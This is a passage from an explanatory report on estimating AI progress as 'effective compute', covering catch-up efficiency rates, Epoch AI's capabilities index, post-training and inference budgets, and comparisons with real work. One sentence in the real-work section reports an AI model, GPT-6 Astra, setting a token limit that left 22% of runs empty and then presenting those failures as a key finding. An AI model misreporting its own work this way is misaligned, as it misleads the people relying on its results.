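MIRI's catch-up analysis, published on LessWrong in December 2025, estimates how fast compute requirements fell without using k. It divides an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a plain average of ten benchmarks, into levels five points apart. For each level, it finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate at which the compute requirement fell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used nearly the same approach with its own index to check its main result.

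| Metric | What the estimate follows | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× (1.5× to 64×) |
| ECI, with k from Llama models | The most capable models at each date | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| ECI, at fixed levels | The least compute that reaches each level | 10× (2× to 400×) |
| Average of ten benchmarks, at fixed levels | The least compute that reaches each level | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) |

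The two catch-up rows measure something different from the others. A company that is catching up already knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. Repeating an achievement therefore takes fewer resources, but these advantages don't help the leader with the next one.

The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than it needed. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute and came out only about a month later. Epoch AI notes that a line through those two points implies a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year. In the MIRI analysis, the slope at one level was 30,000-fold a year. Critics suspected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, caused the high results. Removing both lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold but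 left the median at 16-fold, so the median is the better figure to quote.

Distillation is the most obvious possible explanation for the rest of the gap. The catch-up analysis includes distilled models, which is reasonable because followers do learn from existing models, while the main ECI estimate tries to exclude them. But adding distilled models back to the ECI estimate slightly lowered the yearly gain, to about fivefold. This suggests that distillation doesn't explain the gap, but the comparison is inconclusive because companies seldom disclose which models they distilled, so the dataset without them probably still contained some.

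The choice of metric probably explains more of the gap between the loss-based and index-based estimates. The loss-based estimate leaves out nearly everything that post-training has added since 2023. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That is about threefold a year over two years, and multiplying it by the loss-based rate gives roughly ninefold a year, close to the ECI's catch-up figure. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Part of the reasoning gain isn't a compute saving, however, because the compute figures mostly leave out post-training and reasoning models use more compute to answer each question.

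Errors in the compute figures also push catch-up estimates upwards. Picking the model that used the least compute at each capability level favours models with underestimated compute, and the chance of a large underestimate grows as more models come out. An early version of the MIRI analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold a year because a couple of entries were wrong.

Prices offer a separate check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites yearly price drops of 9-fold to 900-fold for a fixed level of performance. But it attributes much of this to cheaper hardware, pricing, and companies spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. After an adjustment for hardware, the part due to better methods is close to the loss-based rate. This evidence concerns the cost of running models, so it can't settle the matter, but it is a reason to doubt the highest catch-up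 figures.

Policy documents tend not to distinguish between these estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, from a 2024 study. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ FLOP after two years at 3-fold a year, 4 × 10²³ at 16-fold and 3 × 10²² at 60-fold. A regulator setting a compute limit should use a catch-up rate, since the danger is the same whether a follower invented its methods or copied them. Someone forecasting what the leading companies will build next should use a frontier rate.

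### Which benchmarks go in

According to its *Overview*, Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks and looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. To see how much the selection matters, the ECI researchers refitted the index 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out. Growth at the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, with a median of 0.54. With a k of 0.168, this seemingly narrow range corresponds to a wide range of growth in the frontier's effective compute, from 13-fold to 45-fold a year.

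Omitting benchmarks at random also can't reveal a bias that most of them share. The collection is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, and a random half of it is too. Few of the tests resemble ordinary office work, so progress on that work could be much slower than progress on the index.

The weights can change for arbitrary reasons too. The index uses each benchmark's average score, not the results on individual questions. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, it would count double, even though the questions and answers were the same. Using the results for every question would fix this, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

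Companies may also train for the tests they expect to report. The researchers compared capability estimates from nine recent benchmarks that AI companies report with estimates from ten that they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers call this difference small, which it is in units of the index, but with their own value of k it corresponds to a doubling of effective compute. They also counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if at least one of eight companies had ever published a score on it, which is a poor measure of how hard anyone trained for it. The result is therefore only weak evidence for or against gaming.

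Adding a benchmark or model changes the whole fit, so Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when its own results haven't changed. An analyst who needs a stable figure can keep one by saving a dated copy of the data and code. Scores from versions of the index with different benchmarks aren't interchangeable. *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about the group, notes that scores on Anthropic's internal version can't be compared directly with the public ones.

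### Whether one number is enough

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Benchmark results support this better than one might expect. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean both rank models in the same order. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

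The index also predicts METR's time horizon, which was not used to fit the index. The ECI researchers used about 60% of the models that METR had tested to relate the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked the relationship on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average every time. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this is a test of one domain.

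Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single index misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for the most variation. The main component has positive weights on every benchmark listed and captures about half the variance. The second is statistically borderline but easy to interpret. Models that score high on it tend to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. The researchers filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

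The strong general component has two possible explanations. One underlying ability may drive performance on most tasks, so that a company that improves it gets better results everywhere. Or the abilities may be separate, and companies improve them all at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, and companies' spending on specialized training data as stronger evidence.

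How well effective compute predicts performance on untested tasks depends on where models' skills come from. If one ability drives them all, a model with ten times the effective compute should also be better at tasks that no benchmark covers. If companies pay to develop each skill separately, effective compute mostly reflects how many of the tested skills they have paid for, and is a poor guide to untested ones. The truth is probably in between, since models transfer some of what they learn.

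A model's overall index score can obscure large differences between domains. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led Astra 167 to 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, six points above its software score. With a k of 6.5, those six points correspond to a factor of 2.5 in effective compute.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates these separate scores for mathematics, software and, using extra benchmarks, cybersecurity. They are useful for comparing models released around the same time, but they can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software over several years, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. An analyst who wants effective compute for one domain has to fit a separate reference curve to that domain's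 raw scores.

### Too few hard tasks at the top

An index can only measure capability up to the level of its hardest benchmarks. When a benchmark is new and nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve relating capability to benchmark score, so they barely constrain the estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. The ECI researchers think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high. A model that does well on one of these benchmarks could therefore get too high an index score until results for other models come in.

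Scores at or near 100% also cause problems, because a score of exactly 100% on the logistic curve would imply infinite capability. The current version of the index therefore treats anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. If the limit were 99.99%, a perfect score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 would imply a capability 23 points higher, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The model's other scores would reduce this increase but might not eliminate it. A November post by Tim H (2026) states the problem in its title, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. An analyst can test for this sensitivity by changing the limit and refitting the index.

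Benchmark designers have to trade precision against range. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures capability precisely but only over a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level. An index needs several narrow tests whose ranges overlap, and someone has to keep adding harder ones.

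The index now reports how uncertain each score is. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026, and Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. This uncertainty carries over when a score is converted to effective compute. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini has a score of 136.6 in Epoch AI's data, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. With a k of 6.5, that interval covers a factor of 2.2 in effective compute, not counting uncertainty about k.

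### Missing compute figures

The efficiency gain depends on the new model's training compute, which the leading companies rarely publish. Outsiders estimate it from clues about hardware and training time, and any error in the estimate changes the calculated gain by the same factor. If the true compute is twice the estimate, the true gain is half the calculated one.

Secrecy also limits the choice of baseline. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI researcher guesses that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that their developers focus less on small models. A model family with several sizes and known compute is therefore nearly always open. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can check whether those companies' recipes have a k similar to Llama's.

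Missing models can also distort catch-up estimates. The MIRI analysis left out OpenAI's o1 because it had no good compute estimate. o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line for that capability level should start at a lower compute level, and the estimated yearly gain would be smaller.

### Whether a point means the same at every level

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity comes more from the assumed logistic curve than from the data. When the ECI researchers replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well. Other curves would space the models differently. On the paper's scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the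 earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggest that the steady stream of releases before GPT-5 made the later step less striking, or that sparse data on older models distorted the index. Only about 100 of the available scores are from before 2023, so the index doesn't yet reliably cover anything like a decade.

Uneven spacing on the index's scale would barely change the effective compute estimate as long as the baseline models' scores span the new model's score, because stretching part of the scale would move the new model and its neighbours together.

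Above the strongest baseline model, the spacing of index scores matters a great deal, because the calculation assumes that each extra point takes the same factor of compute at every level. That assumption may not hold. Llama 3.1, the newest of the three families, had the lowest k, which could mean that each point takes a larger factor of compute at higher levels, though with four models per family it could also be noise. Reasoning models have also changed the relationship between pretraining and capability. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and all the Llama models used to estimate k came out before then.

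Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5. That gap implies 40 times GPT-5's effective compute if k is 6.5, and 400 times if k is 4. No baseline model scores close enough to Fable 5.2 for us to tell which estimate is more accurate, so the defensible options are to report the whole range or to fit a new curve to a family of reasoning models.

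## Deciding how the model is trained, prompted and run before it is scored

A single model can have several effective-compute figures, even with the same benchmark and reference curve. Its score depends on whether it has had post-training (any training after the main run on text), and on the prompt, the tools available, and how much computing it is allowed to do while answering.

Suppose a newly pretrained model scores 50% on a benchmark, the same as the baseline would with the same training compute. Fine-tuning then raises its score to 70%. On the logistic curve used earlier for single benchmarks, where the log odds rise by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute, that is a 2.7× gain in effective compute. Test loss is usually measured on the pretrained model, so by that metric the gain is still 1×. If the developer then lets the fine-tuned model reason at length and it scores 85%, the benchmark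 gain rises to 7.4×, still from the same pretraining run.

The result also depends on whether the analyst fine-tunes the baseline. If the same fine-tuning would also lift the baseline from 50% to 70%, the new model's gain is 2.7× against the original baseline and 1× against the fine-tuned one. The first comparison includes progress in post-training, while the second isolates progress in pretraining.

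### Why scores can rise without loss falling

Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token of its training text. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, explains that post-training instead aims to make the model follow instructions and complete tasks. Even instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict text, usually counts only the loss on the response. The paper gives this difference in objectives as one reason to be careful when comparing base models with post-trained ones.

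Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is further removed from predicting text. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes successful answers more likely. This training can make loss worse. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained directly for their success rate had very poor perplexity on the correct answers. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, the success rate drops by less than one percentage point, but the loss on that answer rises by 4.6.

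Another reason is that a question can have several acceptable answers. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that reinforcement learning did not improve the likelihood of the test set's answers, and notes that a model may learn to give a different acceptable answer from the one in the dataset. Both experiments measured loss on answers to questions. We have even less reason to expect reinforcement learning to make a model better at predicting ordinary web pages.

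Tools and long reasoning don't affect test loss as it is usually measured, because the model must assign probabilities to possible next tokens immediately, without a calculator, a search engine or room for intermediate steps. Loss can fall if the test allows such help. *RLP* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for writing thoughts that help it predict the next token. The method lowered perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set.

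A pretrained model's loss can still indicate how much the model will gain from post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well. Similarly, longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. But an effective compute figure based on loss alone can't show whether the developer has done any reinforcement learning.

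### The first survey of post-training gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to express such improvements as compute-equivalent gains. It covered tools, prompts, scaffolding (software that organizes a model's work), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

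"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" estimates the gain from an enhancement using published results, without new experiments. When a small enhanced model beats a larger ordinary one, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was over 20×.

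| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Cost of answering, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | None to over 20×, depending on the task | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10× in programming | None | 80× |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26× in mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
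| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback | None to over 3,900× | 0.31% | 1× |

Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figure of 3,900 comes from InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. It was scored on how often people preferred its replies, which is almost exactly what its training optimized. On many standard language benchmarks, InstructGPT showed no gain.

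A very high gain can also mean that extra pretraining does little for that benchmark. After fine-tuning on scientific papers, an 8-billion-parameter model beat one with 540 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, which implies a gain of at least 67×. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated a straight line to get a single estimate instead of a lower bound, and the result was 1,700×. Adding majority voting, where the model submits its most common answer, raised the estimate to 1.2 million×. They found some of these estimates implausible, and the lower bound of 67× is much easier to defend.

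Some of the lower bounds are doubtful too. The largest model in the step-by-step experiments was trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling look less useful than it should have, and the prompt more useful. The prompt produced smaller gains in newer models. There is no meaningful figure for many agents, because a language model without scaffolding can't do the task at any size.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain from several techniques is much smaller than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, also concluded that forecasting needed new experiments. It listed problems with the metric and with its own reliance on an ill-defined "average task".

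Larger models often benefit more from these techniques. Step-by-step prompting helps them more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Applying the same techniques to the whole baseline family therefore makes its reference curve steeper as well as higher. An analyst has to retest the baseline models with the techniques applied, because adding a fixed bonus to their old scores would give the wrong curve.

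### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The tenfold estimate for early reasoning models comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), which fitted an S-curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA. Estimates across several models and benchmarks ranged from 1× to 100×.

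Users could switch long reasoning on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how much of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from training and how much from thinking longer. Epoch AI assumed that the newer model was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, appeared with long reasoning off, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from training and threefold from thinking longer. The split isn't clean, because even with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching long reasoning on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20.

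About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with guessing where a photograph was taken or with creative writing, but a lot with competition mathematics. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so a tenfold gain on benchmarks probably overstates the gain across all the work people do.

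Later research has examined what happens as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run closely predicted the score at 100,000.

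Different training recipes had different performance ceilings. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that performed better with little compute performed worse with a lot. So a compute-equivalent gain measured early in reinforcement learning may not last, even if the benchmark and base model stay the same.

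The ceiling is also hard to estimate from short runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only with more compute than most researchers can afford. Over shorter runs, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. Both made reliable predictions in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but predictions for programming and planning were less consistent. Analysts routinely extrapolate pretraining curves much further than twofold, but these results give little support for doing that with reinforcement learning.

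If the baseline method includes reinforcement learning, the analyst must also decide how to divide the baseline's extra compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If the baseline's share stayed at 5%, the baseline would become increasingly inefficient as compute grew, and the new model would look better than it was. Using the 2020 advice on model size to build a baseline causes the same kind of error.

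The number of attempts matters too. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles solved on the first try. But when the larger models had 16 tries, it barely changed the share solved at least once, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring a large gain in effective compute with one attempt and almost none with 16.

### How much the model may spend on an answer

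One of the main choices in any test is now how much inference compute, the computing a model does while answering, to allow. A July 2026 METR note on measuring agents' ability treats performance as a curve of score against the money, tokens or time used. It compares many ways of reducing that curve to a single number, and three of them cover most of the choices an analyst faces.

The usual approach is to fix the spending per task and report the score. This works well if scores level off early, and the result can be placed directly on a reference curve fitted at the same budget. If scores keep rising, which model scores higher can depend on the budget. Suppose model X scores 60% with $1 per task and 65% with $100, while model Y scores 50% and 80%. If the same logistic curve applies at both budgets, X has 1.6 times Y's effective compute at $1, but Y has 2.4 times X's at $100. METR tries to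 avoid this problem in its time-horizon tests by allowing enough tokens for scores to level off, which is possible only if they eventually do.

A second option is to report the whole curve, which gives a separate effective-compute figure for each compute budget. The analyst has to run the baseline at every budget too, but readers can then pick the budget that matches their own situation. They should check the horizontal axis before judging the slope. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that these charts normally use a logarithmic scale for compute, so a steady rise in score requires exponentially more compute.

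The third option is to compare agents with people at equal cost. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. If the agent is ahead at every budget up to $1,000 and the person is ahead beyond that, the horizon is $1,000. This measure is easy to understand and uses the whole curve. But there is no finite horizon if the agent is ahead at every budget, and the estimate is unstable if the two curves have similar slopes. To convert the horizon into effective compute, the analyst would also need horizons for several baseline models, as with METR's time horizon.

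People and agents should ideally know the budget and the scoring rule in advance, because someone with a week to work will start differently from someone with a day. Spending should also include costs beyond tokens or wages, such as running experiments.

If there is enough money, the best default is to measure the whole curve of score against budget, because nobody can later reconstruct the rest of the curve from the score at one budget.

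### What larger budgets reveal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured many such curves. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Models could submit many answers, and a summary replaced the earlier part of their work when it grew too long. The average gains over the usual budgets varied widely:

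| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

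The gains in programming are small partly because testers already use large budgets there. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within its usual budget, which is small. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems.

Feedback made a big difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. The main scoring method gave credit in both cases if any submission was correct. That is reasonable for a hacker who can see whether an attack worked, but too generous for a patient asking a medical question. Scores fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

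The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

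The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, so a tight token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. However, AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one analysis because, as METR notes, success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit let the test distinguish between models but understated what they could do.

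Effective compute can hide inference compute because it expresses the result entirely as training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. To score 70% on GPQA, the first group needed 1.6 million tokens and the second 111,300. The post describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14. The difference in inference compute is probably even smaller, since models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token.

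An older example from Davidson and colleagues gives a similar exchange rate. A small version of AlphaCode, a programming system, was given 1,000 times as many attempts at each problem as a version trained with 100 times the compute, and beat it. These rates are useful only for rough estimates. Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens eventually stopped helping, and that how much they helped varied with the task. Of two OpenAI models released together, the larger gained five times as much per extra token on a scientific programming benchmark, while the smaller gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

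### Which training compute to count

Post-training also makes it harder to measure how much compute went into a model. In a 2025 post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argued that simple compute counts were becoming a poor guide to capability. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Reasoning training then brought large gains for little extra compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA and o1 77%, although the additional training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

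The total may leave out other compute entirely. With distillation, this includes the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model and to generate its outputs. Generating artificial text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, used about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. Reinforcement learning may also need compute to train and run a separate reward model that judges answers.

Leaving out the compute used for a teacher model and artificial data doesn't change a model's effective compute, but it inflates the model's efficiency gain. If the teacher and the data together took as much compute as the model's own training, counting them would halve the gain.

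Even the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning can be uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an openly released reasoning model, Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute, while Epoch AI put it at a fifth. It would be reasonable to give two totals, one for the model's own training and one that also includes the compute used for the teacher, the artificial data and any reward model. The first is the compute needed to train such a model when the other ingredients already exist, and the second is closer to the compute needed to start from nothing.

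### Conditions to publish with the figure

There is no settled standard for reporting these choices. The American standards agency NIST sought comments until March 2026 on draft guidance for benchmark tests, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of inference budgets and comparing generations of models under matched conditions. For effective compute, a published figure should state:

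- **The model version and training stage.** Give the date of the version tested and say whether it had instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning for this kind of task. Anthropic's safety policy tracked post-training progress by calendar time, so a date can matter as much as a FLOP count.
- **The prompt.** Include its wording, any worked examples, and any instruction to reason step by step.
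- **Tools and scaffolding.** List what the model could use, including web access, code execution and memory, and name the software that organized its work.
- **The inference budget.** Give the limit per task in tokens, time or money, say whether it includes input and hidden reasoning, and report whether the score was still rising at the limit.
- **Attempts and feedback.** State how many answers the model could submit, how the tester chose the one to score, and whether the model learned that an answer was wrong.
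- **The baseline's treatment.** Say whether the baseline models had the same post-training, tools and budget, and how the baseline would divide extra compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.
- **The compute in the divisor.** If the figure is an efficiency gain, list which of the model's training stages it counts, and whether it includes teachers, artificial data and reward models.

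## Checking the metric against real-world impact and risk

Publishing these details makes an effective-compute figure reproducible, but the figure may still be a poor guide to how much a model helps or harms people. Heim and Koessler's principle implies that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the metric used to calculate it. They add that capability, however well measured, is only a proxy for risk.

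Part of the risk depends on conditions outside the model. A model with strong hacking skills is less dangerous if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, if few people are both able and willing to misuse it, or if institutions recover quickly from attacks. The number of users affects only some risks. Accidents become more likely as more people rely on a model, but a criminal who steals an unreleased model can do damage before it has any users.

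The risk a model poses can change while its score stays the same. Heim and Koessler therefore doubt that regulators should aim at a constant level of capability over time, because society may get better at coping with it. They also warn that effective compute can look like a complete measure of risk because it combines compute with performance, which may lead people to underestimate the need for a proper risk assessment. Estimating risk directly would be ideal, but they rate it as one of the hardest metrics to measure. There is little historical data, so estimates depend heavily on expert judgement.

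It is easier to check whether models with higher scores do better at real work, useful or dangerous.

### Scores compared with real work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The graders applied the standards they expect of employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

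In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, which were roughly level there. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and none of the six models met the employee standard. Measured by the index, the two leaders have about the same effective compute, but on the logistic curve used earlier for single benchmarks, the gap between 65% and 82% corresponds to a 2.8-fold difference in effective compute. That figure is only illustrative, because nobody has fitted a reference curve to these tasks.

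Between the two rounds, Anthropic went from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 and gained about eight points on the index and 17 on the work tasks. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and gained several points on the index but none on the work tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, similar gains on the index came with a large improvement in usefulness at one company and none at the other.

With so few tasks, these results are imprecise. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a measured gap of 17 points is probably real, but the true gap could easily be as small as 8.5 points or as large as 25.5. The tasks also come from a single research organization, whose work is unlike most people's.

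A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model saves 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues point out that all of those outputs would have needed revision, and some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

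Epoch AI has dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Dropping solved tasks keeps attention on what models still can't do, but it makes the average unsuitable for measuring long-run progress. The average could stay at 65% for years while models took over more and more of the work, so a reference curve needs a fixed set of tasks that includes the easy ones.

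Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than economic impact. Many benchmarks compare new models with old ones instead of with people, most use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Using easily graded tasks adds to the bias from reinforcement learning, which also favours tasks with checkable answers.

A comment under Hong and colleagues' article gives an older and more extreme example. GPT-5 scored about 57% on a broad set of cognitive tests but could automate only 1.7% of the 240 real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do today, but they show that a model can score respectably on tests and still produce little usable work.

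Choosing a metric remains a problem with work-based tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They picked the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, but still found Astra weak at software engineering. Lee had found that its predecessor trailed a Claude model in the same field, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A software company and a chip designer could therefore both use realistic tasks and reach opposite conclusions about which model is ahead.

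Another approach is to measure how much faster people work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment is a strength, since better researchers might otherwise have chosen the better model, and hours saved are easy to understand. But the pilot covered only one task, and AI tends to do best on tasks like it, where a computer can measure the result exactly.

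Any organization can run a small version of these checks by picking a few dozen tasks from its own work, testing several older models as well as the newest, and having people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the older models rank in the same order on these tasks as on the chosen metric, the metric is probably good enough for broad comparisons. If two new models are within a few index points of each other, the organization should rely on the results from its own tasks.

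### A dangerous skill inside a general score

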